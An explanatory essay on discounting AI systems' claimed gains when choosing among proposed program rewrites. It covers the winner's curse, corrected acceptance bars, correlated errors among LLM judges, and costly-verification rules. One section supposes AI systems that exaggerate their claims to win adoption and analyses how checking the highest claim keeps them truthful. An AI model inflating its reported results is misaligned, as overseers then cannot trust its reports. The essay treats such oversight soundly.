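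The number of rivals matters to someone whose prior is wrong. In a comment published with Senn's blog post, Dawid wrote that when people choose what to estimate after seeing the data, the sensitivity of the results to the prior can be "enormously inflated". modsimopt adds that people's priors are generally wider than the true distribution because they reflect ignorance, so some of the optimizer's curse usually remains after the correction.

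Estimating the prior from data is the obvious answer, and *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) summarizes an influential way to do it, proposed by the statistician Bradley Efron in 2011. Efron worked with thousands of estimates at once, and he relied on the same immunity to selection that puzzled Dawid. His method uses Tweedie's formula, which for normal errors is

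$$\hat\mu = V + e^2\,\frac{d}{dV}\ln f(V),$$

where $f(V)$ describes how common claims of size $V$ are. If claims become rarer as $V$ increases, the derivative is negative and the claim moves down. The reason is that more proposals sit just below $V$, where a lucky error could have lifted them to it, than just above. In the running example the derivative is $-(V+1)/2$, and the formula again gives $-0.5+0.5V$.

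Because the true values don't appear in Tweedie's formula, an analyst can estimate $f$ and its slope directly from the observed estimates without stating a prior, as Du and Hu (2019) point out in *An Empirical Bayes Method for Chi-Squared Data*. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) builds on the same property. But estimating the slope takes many claims, particularly at the high end, where the winners are. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, reckons that estimating the full distribution of drug effects from experience would take dozens of true effects, if not hundreds or thousands, which would take a while to collect at five claims a night.

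It also matters which proposals the data come from. Suppose the engineer has measured only the rewrites that ranked first. Their true savings average −0.18. If she treats them as typical of all proposals, she will forecast that the next winner saves ten minutes a night, when on average it loses 11. Her measurements are accurate, but they describe only winners, and she is discounting a winner's claim as if its error averaged zero. Senn's simulation suggests that, if she also kept the claims, she would do better to fit a line that predicts true savings from them. That line is the same for winners as for other proposals.

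Records of claims alone are more misleading if the systems submit only their best drafts. With 100 drafts each, the submitted claims average 2.55 hours and have a standard deviation of about 0.6. The engineer knows that errors alone have a standard deviation of 1, so she would conclude that the rewrites don't differ and that each saves about 2.55 hours. The winner actually saves 1.15 hours. She could still notice that something is wrong, because ordinary unselected claims can't vary less than their own errors.

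Medical research has the same gap in its records. van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from the Medline database, expressed as multiples of their standard errors, and found conspicuously few between −2 and 2, the range researchers regard as statistically insignificant. A prior based on these results would make small effects seem rare. So they also gathered 732 results from 51 articles in which the researchers had tested a list of candidate factors before choosing which to pursue. Small results were the most common in that sample.

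Hu and Tang's self-rewriting programs can estimate the weight more conveniently, from the saved scores of all candidates, including the losers. In their experiments with 16 test questions, the winners' measured advantage over their rivals was 5.0 percentage points too high on average. Multiplying it by the estimated weight brought the average within 0.6 points of the truth. But a weight estimated from a single run was imprecise, so any one forecast could still be far off.

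Companies that run online experiments face the same curse because they test many small changes on samples of their users and launch the ones that score well. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction method developed at Meta. It estimates the prior from experimental data and also gives each experiment its own "local" discount factor, so that a poor prior does less harm. The calculation needs no heavy numerical computing, which helps a company that has to correct a great many experiments. By 2026 the developers had run their own tests, in simulations and on real experiments at Meta, and reported less bias and more reliable uncertainty ranges than existing methods gave, even when some of the assumptions were badly wrong.

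Elsewhere the correction is not routine. Bastani and colleagues collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in the past decade in *Management Science*, the journal where Smith and Winkler's paper appeared. All but two evaluated their decisions with a method that is open to the winner's curse.

### Claims that are too high to believe

If errors are normal and the claims are equally reliable, a higher claim always has a higher discounted value. But some evaluations break. For example, a timing script might crash halfway through and report the job as finished, and the resulting claim would have almost nothing to do with the rewrite being timed.

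Suppose the true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In 95% of cases the evaluation works and its error has a standard deviation of 1. In the other 5% it is broken and its error has a standard deviation of 10. The overseer can't see which evaluations are broken, but she can partly infer it from the size of the claim $V$, because working evaluations rarely produce claims above 4 and broken ones often do. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the evaluation was broken, and the discounted claim is an average of $V/2$ (the expected true value if it worked) and $V/101$ (the expected true value if it was broken), weighted by that probability.

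| Claim | Probability that the evaluation was broken | Discounted claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 27% | 1.47 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.61 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.08 |

The discounted value peaks at about 1.53, for claims of around 3.6, and falls sharply for higher claims. A claim of 5 is worth about as much as a claim of 1.2, and a claim of 8 is worth almost nothing. If two systems claim 8 and 3, the overseer should therefore prefer the system that claims 3, even though its claim is lower.

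More systems make the problem worse. The chance that at least one evaluation is broken is 23% with five systems and 64% with twenty. Many broken evaluations produce unremarkable or negative claims that don't rank highest, but with twenty systems the highest claim still comes from a broken evaluation in about one round in three.

The overseer can't fix this by using the normal formula with a larger error variance. The variance of all the errors together is 5.95, which gives a weight of 0.14. She would discount a claim of 2 to 0.29, which is far too low, and a claim of 8 to 1.15, which is far too high. Hu and Tang found a milder version of the problem in the true values of their candidates, because a few rewritten instructions were extremely bad. The normal formula made scores look more reliable than they were, and its predictions were about half as accurate as those based on the actual distribution.

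An overseer can't tell from the claims alone whether the high ones come from good proposals or broken evaluations. Suppose every evaluation works, with an error standard deviation of 1, but 5% of the proposals are radical ideas whose true values have a standard deviation of 10. The distribution of claims is then exactly the same as with the broken evaluations, but a claim of 8 has an expected true value of 7.92 instead of 0.08. Tweedie's formula, which assumes normal errors, gives 7.92 in both cases. Checking a few of the highest claims would soon show which case applies, but no number of unchecked claims could.

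## What changes when a claim must beat a default

Ranking the discounted claims shows the engineer which rewrite looks best, but not whether it beats the program she already runs. The rule described at the start handles this by requiring a claim to be above 0. This requirement is a second selection step, and it favors claims with positive errors even when there is only one proposal.

### A single proposal can be overestimated too

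Suppose one system proposes a rewrite that would make the job an hour slower, and its errors have a standard deviation of one hour. Without a bar, its claimed saving is unbiased and averages −1 hour. The claim beats the default only if the error is above +1 hour, which happens 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that such errors average 1.53 standard deviations. If the engineer accepts the rewrite, she therefore expects, on average, to save about half an hour a night but loses an hour.

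The same calculation for other true values, with the same errors, gives:

| True value | Chance that the claim is above 0 | Average error when it is | Average claim when it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 2.37 | 0.37 |
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.06 | 2.06 |

The first and third rewrites differ by two hours in true value, but when they pass, their average claims differ by only 26 minutes. The bar rejects most of the bad rewrites, but those that pass have claims similar to those of mediocre ones.

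van Zwet and Cator prove a general version for normal errors. Estimates that pass a threshold are too large on average, and the excess grows with the error and with the height of the threshold. It shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Their threshold applies to the size of an estimate in either direction.

A claim that must beat a default is subject to the satisficer's curse, which Marks calls the most general of the three curses. The highest of several claims can be seen as one that has cleared a threshold set by its best rival. Marks defines the curse with a positive threshold, but as the table shows, a threshold of 0 is enough to produce it.

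Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, uses the same effect to explain why people often do worse after a promotion. He imagines a firm that promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row. When the promoted employees try to repeat this, only one in eight succeeds. He adds that film sequels tend to be worse than the originals for the same reason.

The effect can be expensive when someone pays for claims that pass. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) studies contests that reward each improvement on the best entry so far, as measured by a noisy scorer. In a simulated contest, the gains measured at acceptance totaled 6,974 units, but the true gain was 3,194. The paper proposes measuring each accepted entry again, along with the entry it replaces, and paying only for the gain in the second measurement.

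### The corrected bar

The engineer should prefer a rewrite to the default if its discounted claim is above 0. From the discount formula, this means

$$m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(V-m) > 0 .$$

Moving $m$ to the other side and dividing by the weight gives $V-m > -m\,(1+e^2/s^2)$, and adding $m$ to both sides gives

$$V > -m\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

The overseer should expect a proposal to beat the default only if its claimed advantage exceeds the average proposal's shortfall against the default, multiplied by the ratio of error variance to the variance of true values. In the running example, the shortfall is one hour and the variances are equal, so a rewrite must claim to save more than an hour before the engineer should expect it to save any time.

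The table shows how each bar affects 100 proposals that arrive one at a time. About 16 of them are truly better than the old program.

| Bar | Proposals that pass | Of these, better than the old program | Average claim of those that pass | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 11 | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 1.64 | 0.32 |

The corrected bar rejects about 11 of the 16 good rewrites, while the bar of 0 rejects five. The corrected bar is still better for an engineer who installs whatever passes, because it keeps out many more bad rewrites. But the claims that pass it are 1.32 hours too high on average, compared with 0.92 for the bar of 0, so she still has to discount a claim that has passed before she reports it to her manager.

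Lazear describes the same trade-off in promotions. A higher cutoff reduces the risk of promoting someone unqualified but increases the risk of passing over someone qualified. He shows that when fewer than half of the candidates are suited to the harder job, the firm should set the cutoff above the ability the job requires. This holds for any symmetric distributions with a single peak, not just normal ones. In his example, ability and luck vary equally and the job requires ability two standard deviations above average. The firm should then promote only people who appear to be at least about four standard deviations above average.

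In *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, Rasmusen (1992) derived the formula for the corrected bar to explain why managers seem to turn down profitable projects. In one of his examples, the current policy is worth 100, the average new policy is worth 90, and both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 15. The manager should then adopt a new policy only if it appears to be worth at least 110. If the errors had a standard deviation of 40, the bar would rise to 171. Risk aversion could also produce a bar of 110, but Rasmusen estimates that the manager would have to be about four times as risk-averse as stock market investors.

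He cites a complaint that American firms demanded returns of 30% or more on new projects while earning less than 20%. Firms that raised their required return to correct for the optimizer's curse would show the same gap. In a survey he also cites, 80% of financial officers thought revenue forecasts for proposed projects were overstated. Many blamed deliberate exaggeration or inexperience, but even unbiased forecasts would seem overstated if firms accepted only the projects whose forecasts cleared the bar. One large company's records don't fit this pattern, since 26 of its forecasts for 57 new products and processes were too high and 25 were too low.

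With five systems, the highest claim is above 0 in 75% of rounds and above the corrected bar of 1 in 34%. An engineer who tests the winner whenever it passes would run more than twice as many tests with the bar at 0 as with the bar at 1. If she installed the winner without testing it, she would save less than a minute a night on average with the bar at 0 and about seven minutes with the bar at 1.

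The corrected bar separates rewrites that are worth installing unchecked from those that aren't. A claim just below the bar may still be worth checking if the check takes little enough effort, because the engineer can discard the rewrite after a bad result.

She doesn't need to get the bar exactly right. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) points out that each wrong acceptance or rejection loses only the distance between the option's value and the threshold, so mistakes near the threshold do little harm. In the running example, a bar half an hour too low or too high reduces the seven-minute saving by one or two minutes. A bar an hour too low reduces it by six minutes, and one an hour too high reduces it by three.

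The formula divides by $s^2$, though, so misjudging $s$ can easily put the bar far from where it should be. If the engineer believed that true values had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, she would set the bar at 15 minutes. If she believed it was 0.5, she would set it at four hours and almost never accept anything.

### When a bar of 0 is right, and when it is too strict

If the average proposal is exactly as good as the default, $m$ is 0 and so is the corrected bar, however large the errors are. Positive claims are still too high on average. If the variances are equal, a rewrite with a claimed gain of two hours is worth one hour on average. That is still better than the default, so a bar of 0 leads to the right decision.

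A bar of 0 is also right if the systems have already discounted their claims. If the engineer applied the corrected bar to discounted claims, at least one of five systems would pass it in only about 1% of rounds. Rasmusen argues for separating measurement from discounting, so that a staff member measures a project and the boss, who knows how such projects usually turn out, applies the discount. An engineer who asks AI systems for estimates would have to tell them whether to apply the discount themselves.

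If the average proposal is better than the default, the corrected bar is negative and a bar of 0 is too strict. For example, if the average rewrite saves half an hour, the bar is −0.5. A rewrite with a slightly negative claim probably still saves a few minutes, because the claim is more likely to be too low than too high. With a single system, a bar of 0 would wrongly reject 12% of proposals. With five systems, the choice of bar hardly matters, because at least one claim is nearly always above 0.

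Rasmusen adds a qualification. If the average proposal beats the default, an unevaluated proposal will on average beat both the default and a proposal with a negative claim. A manager who can get another proposal from the same pool should therefore take it without evaluating it.

The right bar can change sign quickly. Hu and Tang measured rewritten instructions for a small language model that sorts questions into categories. The first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction were 5.6 percentage points better than the original on average. Later rewrites were 9.4 points worse than the instruction they were meant to replace. If the errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is plausible for a 16-question test, the bar would be about −8 points for the first rewrites and +19 for later ones.

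Hu and Tang also required the measured gain to be positive, so an instruction that scored seven points worse than the old one could not replace it. They added this requirement after an automatic version of the rule, which estimated $s^2$ from its own history, arrived at a value near zero and began accepting rewrites that had scored worse.

A conventional significance test is a poor substitute for the corrected bar because it ignores the quality of the proposals. At the usual 5% level, it would set the bar at 1.64 times the standard deviation of the errors, or 1.64 hours in the running example, which is too strict. If the average rewrite were two hours worse than the default, the corrected bar would be two hours and the test would be too lenient.

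The favored-agent mechanism also requires a claim to pass a threshold, but that threshold is meant to keep rivals truthful, so it need not equal the one a claim must pass to beat the default.

### More systems, more claims above the bar

If the claims are independent and each has probability $p$ of passing the bar, the chance that at least one of $n$ claims passes is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table applies this formula to the running example.

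| Number of systems | Highest claim above 0 | Highest claim above the corrected bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 8% |
| 5 | 75% | 34% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 81% |

With twenty systems, the bar of 0 almost never rules out a claim. The corrected bar stays at one hour however many systems compete, for the same reason that the discount doesn't depend on the number of rivals. More claims pass the corrected bar when more systems compete, because there are more chances of a good rewrite.

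With twenty systems, the choice of bar matters less for an engineer who installs the winner without checking it. She saves 19 minutes a night with the bar at 0 and 21 with the corrected bar, because the highest of twenty claims is usually well above both.

This assumes that some of the proposals are good. Suppose instead that every rewrite makes the job exactly one hour slower, so the claims differ only because of their errors. At least one of five claims will still be above 0 in 58% of rounds, and at least one of twenty in 97%. Hu and Tang analyze this case for programs that rewrite themselves repeatedly. If every batch of proposals is equally harmful, the program gets steadily worse while each accepted change is claimed to be an improvement, and adding candidates speeds the decline. The corrected bar would prevent this decline because the bar rises without limit as $s$ approaches 0.

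A significance test gives less protection than it appears to when there are several candidates. Its 5% error rate applies to one candidate chosen in advance. If five rewrites are all exactly as good as the old program and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one passes the test 23% of the time.

### Errors that raise every claim

A shared error cancels when the engineer ranks the claims, but not when she compares the winner with the default, which doesn't contain it.

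One source of shared error is the measurement of the default. A system that claims to save an hour has timed the old program as well as its own. Suppose all five systems compare their rewrites with the same single run of the old program. If that run was slow, all five claims are too high. If every timing is equally noisy, the error in timing the old program accounts for half of each claim's error variance. Hu and Tang found a similar split in their experiments, with 44% to 60% of the error variance specific to the candidate and the rest shared.

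Hu and Tang's formula for the discounted claim separates two pieces of evidence. Write $e_c$ for the standard deviation of the shared error, $e_o$ for that of each system's own error, and $\bar V$ for the average of the $n$ claims. Then

$$\hat\mu_i = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e_o^2}\,(V_i-\bar V) + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e_o^2+n\,e_c^2}\,(\bar V-m).$$

The first fraction is the weight on a claim's lead over the average claim. The second is the weight on the common level, which is how far the average claim is above what the engineer expected. With no shared error, the two weights are equal and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In the running example, $s^2$ is 1, and if half of the error variance is shared, $e_o^2$ and $e_c^2$ are both 0.5. With five systems, the weight is then 0.67 on the lead and 0.25 on the common level.

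Suppose all five systems claim to save 1.2 hours. If their errors were independent, each rewrite would have an expected saving of $-1+0.5\times2.2=0.10$ hours, or six minutes. If half of the error variance is shared, the expected saving is $-1+0.25\times2.2=-0.45$ hours, so each rewrite would make the job 27 minutes slower on average. In that case, the engineer should keep the old program despite all five claims.

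The size the highest claim needs to beat the default now depends on the other claims. If the five claims average −1 hour, as they usually do, the highest needs to be only half an hour, because a large lead over the others is fairly reliable evidence. If they average +1 hour, it needs to be 1.75 hours.

The average claim becomes less informative as the number of systems grows. With twenty systems its weight falls to 0.09, and twenty identical claims would have to exceed 10.5 hours before any of the rewrites was expected to beat the default. The formula assumes that each system's proposal is good or bad independently of the others, so the average true value of twenty proposals is almost certainly near −1. If the claims average 1.2, a shared error is by far the most likely explanation.

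This assumption may be too strong, because the average quality of proposals can also vary from night to night. If half of the variance in true values is also shared, the weight on the common level is 0.5 for any number of systems, so twenty systems that all claim 1.2 hours are as convincing as one.

Measuring the default more accurately helps more than adding rivals. If the engineer times the old program five times and gives every system the average, the shared variance falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the weight on the common level rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Five claims of 1.2 hours then imply an expected saving of six minutes again. Repeated timing helps only if the shared error is random variation between runs. If the test data are unrepresentative, she has to time the programs on other data.

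### Agreement between AI systems

The engineer might instead ask the losing systems whether the winner's rewrite is really better than the old program. Their opinions are worth less than their number suggests if they tend to make the same mistakes. For sources with equally variable errors and an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ opinions carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

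independent ones. However many sources she adds, the total never exceeds $1/\rho$. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem long before there were AI systems to consult. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* shows that the value of each further source can fall very quickly when the errors are correlated.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated the errors are among language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as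 they would by chance.

Models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company, so asking a rival company's model adds little independence. Adding small open models helped more: five of them combined with six leading models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority verdict of the three leading models from different companies was still more accurate than that of the mixed group of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%), so greater independence doesn't justify replacing accurate judges with less accurate ones.

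Two other studies found the same pattern in different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters found 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster, but that applies to people too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a difficult multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and both were confident in it. This was an exploratory test with only 46 questions, and the result wasn't statistically significant for one of the three Claude models.

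None of these studies asked systems to estimate the value of their own proposals, so the correlations may not carry over to the engineer's case. In all three, though, agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been if the opinions had been independent.

### A default that was itself a winner

So far we have assumed that the default's value is known to be exactly 0. In practice the old program may have won an earlier round, and the engineer's record of its performance may be the claim that won. That record is probably too high, like any winning claim. *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (2026) describes this bias in methods that repeatedly try a random change and keep it if it measures better.

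If new systems have to beat the recorded figure, the error in that figure raises the bar for all of them. Hu and Tang call this possibility "lock-in". It could protect a program from harmful changes or preserve one that won mostly by luck. They couldn't isolate the net effect. In their experiments, however, gains measured against an earlier winner were less overstated than the model for a fresh test predicted, which is consistent with lock-in.

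In the running example, the inflated record does no harm at first. If the current program won with a claim of $V_0$ and the engineer has learned nothing more about it, she should discount $V_0$ by the same formula as a new claim. Both move halfway toward −1, so the new rewrite has the higher expected value exactly when its raw claim is above $V_0$. Rasmusen makes the same point about firms. The corrected bar exists because the manager knows the status quo's value but only estimates the alternatives, and the correction disappears if both values are estimates of equal quality.

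When five systems compete and the winner has to beat 0, its claim averages 1.04 hours and its true saving averages 0.02 hours. For a default known to be worth 0.02 hours, the corrected bar on the original scale is also 1.04 hours.

The record stops being a good bar once the engineer has better information than the claim. After the rewrite has run for a few weeks, she can see how much time it really saves. If it makes the job half an hour slower, the right bar for new claims is 0, measured as before against the original program. A bar of 1.04 would then exclude many rewrites worth having.

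A record from a broken evaluation is worse because it can lock in the current program. If a crashed timing script once reported a saving of eight hours, and the engineer compares every new claim with that figure, she will probably never replace the program. Lock-in can also fail to happen when it would be useful. If the current program won because it happened to suit the test data, and new rewrites are variants that suit the same data, their claims are inflated too, and the record gives no protection against them.

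Even with ordinary errors, an overseer who relies on the record will eventually change programs only rarely. If all claims come from the same distribution, the chance that one of five new claims beats all 45 earlier ones is 5 in 50, or 10%. She can avoid relying on a lucky old measurement by timing the current program again alongside each new batch.

A default that really is better should be harder to replace. Suppose the engineer installs a rewrite and confirms that it saves half an hour. New proposals still come from the same pool, so the average one is now 1.5 hours worse than her default. Measured against the original default, the corrected bar rises from one hour to two, and the chance that at least one of five systems clears it falls from 34% to 8%. Rasmusen uses this effect to explain why successful firms adopt fewer innovations than struggling ones and why they should spend less looking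 for them.

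## Why checking only the highest claim can keep rivals truthful

So far, every system has reported the number that its own evaluation gave. Now suppose that each system tries to get its proposal adopted, as it might if its training rewarded adoption, and states whatever number makes adoption most likely. If the engineer always installs the rewrite with the highest claim, a system that expects to save one hour does better by claiming ten. Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, observes that trying to give an award to the candidate with the highest value "encourages all agents to exaggerate". Discounting the claims doesn't help, because once every system claims the maximum, the claims contain no information.

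The threat of a check can make honest claims worthwhile again. Under fairly strong assumptions, one check per round is enough, and the overseer should check the highest claim.

### One award and no payments

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers someone with a single award to give, such as a dean with one job opening for several departments or a government choosing the town for a new hospital. Every candidate wants the award and knows how valuable it would be to choose them, but the person deciding knows only how such values usually vary. In the engineer's case, the candidates are the AI systems, the award is installation, and the value is the true value of the rewrite.

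This setup involves no payments. Economists usually sort candidates with an auction, but a firm that made its own departments bid for a project would only be collecting money it had just given them, and an AI system has nothing to bid with. Instead, the overseer can check a proposal at a cost $c$, which reveals its true value exactly. Each system knows exactly what its proposal is worth, so an honest claim contains no error, and it tries only to maximize the chance that its proposal is adopted. The true values are independent of one another, and the overseer commits to her rule before she sees any claims.

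Suppose each true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (a uniform distribution), and a check costs 0.08 on the same scale. For now, also assume that adopting nothing is worth 0. Ben-Porath and colleagues use the same range of values to explain their rule. They don't work out its results, but their formulas make them easy to calculate.

Without checks, every system claims 1. The overseer can do no better than pick a proposal at random, which brings her 0.5 on average.

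### Building the rule

Two systems, A and B, each claim a value for their own proposal. An overseer always checks the higher claim and adopts that proposal if the claim is true. Suppose B's proposal is worth 0.3 and A's is worth 0.6. B can outrank A only by lying, and the check would expose the lie. Understating would only make a system more likely to lose. Both systems therefore tell the truth, and the overseer gets the better proposal every time. The better proposal is worth 0.667 on average, or 0.587 after a deduction for the check.

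Checking the higher claim wastes money when that claim is below 0.08, the cost of the check. In that case, the overseer does better to skip the check and adopt nothing. A system with a proposal worth 0.05 could still claim more than 0.08, but that would trigger the check.

Adopting nothing is also wasteful, because even a poor proposal is worth more than 0. The overseer could adopt one unchecked, but if she chose the one with the higher claim, every system with a poor proposal would claim 0.079. So she picks a system in advance, say A, and adopts its proposal whenever both claims are below 0.08, because no system can change that choice by lying about a poor proposal.

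The overseer can skip one more check. Suppose A claims 0.5 and B claims 0.05. Under the rule so far, she would check A. But A would have won even with a claim of 0.03, because B's claim is below 0.08. A therefore gains nothing by exaggerating in such a round, and she can adopt A's proposal unchecked. A's claim matters only when B claims more than 0.08, and then she checks whichever claim is higher.

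This is a favored-agent mechanism, with A as the favored agent. The overseer looks at A's claim only if B claims more than 0.08. A different threshold would keep the systems equally truthful, and the best one is 0.40, for reasons explained below. The table shows the overseer's average result, after paying for checks.

| Rule | Two systems | Five systems |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.500 | 0.500 |
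| Always check the highest claim | 0.587 | 0.753 |
| Adopt A's proposal unchecked unless a rival claims more than 0.08 | 0.593 | 0.753 |
| Adopt A's proposal unchecked unless a rival claims more than 0.40 | 0.608 | 0.754 |
| Know every true value for free | 0.667 | 0.833 |

Most of the benefit comes from the threat of a check. Choosing when to skip the check adds a little more benefit when two systems compete and almost none when five do.

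Organizations often do something similar. A manager may have a particular unit in mind for a new project and look further only if another unit makes a strong case. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe their mechanism as essentially a way of setting the right default.

### How often the overseer has to check

The steps above show that no system gains by lying under this rule. To compare it with all other rules, we need a general condition for truthfulness. Let $p_i(V)$ be the chance that system $i$ wins with a claim of $V$ when its rivals are truthful, and let $q_i(V)$ be the chance that the overseer checks the claim and it wins. A false claim of $V$ wins only when the overseer doesn't check it, so it wins with probability $p_i(V)-q_i(V)$, whatever the proposal is really worth.

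The system most tempted to lie is therefore the one whose honest claim has the worst chance of winning. Call that chance $\varphi_i$. If lying doesn't pay for this system, it doesn't pay for any, so the condition is

$$p_i(V)-q_i(V)\;\le\;\varphi_i \quad\text{for every claim } V.$$

Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, express the condition for truthful claims as a minimum frequency of checking. If a claim wins more often than the least promising honest claim, it must be checked often enough that making it falsely brings no advantage.

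In the two-system example, A wins whenever B claims less than 0.40, so $\varphi_A$ is 0.4. A claim of 0.9 from A wins 90% of rounds if it is true, and the overseer checks it in the 50% of rounds where B claims between 0.4 and 0.9. If it is a lie, A wins only the other 40%, the same share it would win with an honest claim of 0. For B, $\varphi_B$ is 0, so the overseer has to check B every time it is about to win.

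The condition also shows what the overseer gives up by favoring a system. If she checks no more than she has to, her average result is

$$\sum_i \Big( E\big[\,p_i(\mu_i)\,(\mu_i-c_i)\,\big]+\varphi_i\,c_i \Big).$$

The overseer checks each proposal she adopts, except that she skips a share $\varphi_i$ of the checks on system $i$. Raising $\varphi_i$ lets her skip more checks but requires her to adopt some poor proposals from that system.

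Ben-Porath and colleagues explain in their online appendix why the overseer never needs a second check. Checking a system that is going to lose anyway doesn't affect its incentives, so only a check on the prospective winner deters lying. She also gains nothing by checking the systems one after another and deciding as she goes, because every claim in this model is true and a check always confirms it. Checks are useful only for deterring lies.

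Telling the truth is a best choice for each system whatever its rivals claim, but for some systems lying is just as good. If B's proposal is worth 0.2, B loses whether it claims 0.2 or 0.9, and if it claims 0.9 the overseer may run a check that doesn't benefit her. In a footnote, Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that if a check exposes a lie, the overseer picks another system at random, checks it, and gives it the award if it told the truth. An honest system with a poor proposal then has some chance of winning when a rival lies.

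The overseer could also penalize a liar beyond rejecting its proposal. If the penalty hurts a system as much as winning would benefit it, she needs to check only half as often, and the rule works as if a check cost 0.04 instead of 0.08. B then has to claim only 0.28, rather than 0.40, before the overseer checks A's claim. This calculation assumes that every system benefits equally from winning, however good its proposal is. For AI systems, the penalty might be exclusion from later rounds, but that would deter only systems whose behavior responds to it.

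### Where to set the threshold

The overseer compares two options to decide how high B's claim must be before she checks. If she adopts A's proposal unchecked, she gets 0.5 on average. If she checks the higher claim, she gets the value of the better proposal minus 0.08 for the check. When B claims 0.3, the better proposal is worth 0.545 on average, or 0.465 after the check, so she should adopt A's unchecked. When B claims 0.5, the better proposal is worth 0.625 on average, or 0.545 after the check, so she should check.

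The two options are equally good when B's claim is $t^*$, defined by

$$E[\mu_A]=E\big[\max(\mu_A,\,t^*)\big]-c .$$

Rearranging this gives

$$\int_0^{t^*}F(x)\,dx=c,$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that A's proposal is worth less than $x$. The integral is the average amount by which A's proposal falls short of $t^*$, counting a proposal above $t^*$ as no shortfall. That is what the overseer loses on average by adopting A's proposal without looking, and at $t^*$ it equals the cost of a check. (The formula resembles one in the economist Martin Weitzman's rule for searching among options, but differs from it in one term.)

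For the uniform distribution, $F(x)=x$, so the integral is $(t^*)^2/2$. Setting this equal to 0.08 gives $t^*=0.4$. Ben-Porath and colleagues subtract the checking cost from each claim before making any comparison, because that cost may differ between systems. Their threshold is therefore $t^*-c=0.32$. A claim of 0.40 with a checking cost of 0.08 just reaches it, since $0.40-0.08=0.32$.

A rule is optimal if and only if it is essentially a favored-agent mechanism with the best choice of favored agent and threshold, or a random choice among several such mechanisms (Theorem 1). "Essentially" allows for differences that occur with probability zero. The theorem covers every rule the overseer could commit to, including rules with several rounds of questions and checks. If she favors system $i$, the only optimal threshold is $t_i^*-c_i$ (Theorem 2). It is optimal to favor the system with the highest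 $t_i^*-c_i$ (Theorem 3). If the systems are identical, they all tie and she can choose one at random.

Erlanson and Kleiner found a much shorter proof of the main step than the original. In their proof, the overseer allocates chances of winning under the constraint that proposals above a given level can't win more often than such proposals turn up. She starts with the highest possible value, net of the cost of checking, and gives it as much chance of winning as the constraint allows. Then she does the same for the next highest, and so on down, until the remaining chance is only just enough to give each system its minimum $\varphi_i$. The value where she stops is the threshold. Above it the highest net claim wins, and below it the size of a claim makes no difference.

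Their paper also explains why the best rule makes honesty the right choice in every round, not just on average. For any rule that makes honesty the right choice on average, another rule makes it the right choice whatever the rivals' values, with the same expected cost of checking and the same chances of winning. This equivalence fails when checks are imperfect.

Even the best rule yields less than the overseer would get by knowing the true values without checking. In the two-system example, the gap is 0.059. Checking in 60% of rounds accounts for 0.048 of it, and the other 0.011 comes from rounds where B's proposal is better than A's but worth less than 0.40. If one system takes more resources to check than another, its proposal can also lose even when it is better.

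### More rivals, the same threshold

The threshold $t^*$ depends only on the favored system's own distribution and the cost of checking it, so with identical systems it is 0.32 whether there are two or two hundred. Adding systems does reduce how often the overseer can skip a check. A wins unchecked only if every rival claims less than 0.40, which happens in 40% of rounds with two systems and 2.6% with five. With twenty, the overseer checks the highest claim in almost every round.

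This depends on the overseer being able to take the whole award away from a liar. Li examines what happens when she can take back only part of it, for instance because she discovers the truth late. An engineer who finds out after three weeks that a rewrite is slow can remove it, but the system has already had three weeks of adoption. A system then gains something from a false claim even if the overseer always checks it, so a system with a poor proposal needs a reasonable chance of winning honestly to stay truthful, and more rivals reduce that chance.

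In the uniform example, Li's condition implies that the overseer can keep the simple rule with two systems if she can take back at least about 77% of the benefit. With five systems, she has to take back more than 99%. If she can't, she has to make high claims less attractive. Li finds that the best rule among identical candidates then treats all claims above an upper limit alike and chooses among them at random. With very many candidates, this rule becomes a shortlist. Every candidate above a single cutoff is listed, others are added with some probability, and the overseer picks one from the list at random. She checks that candidate only if its claim was above the cutoff.

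### The overseer's own default

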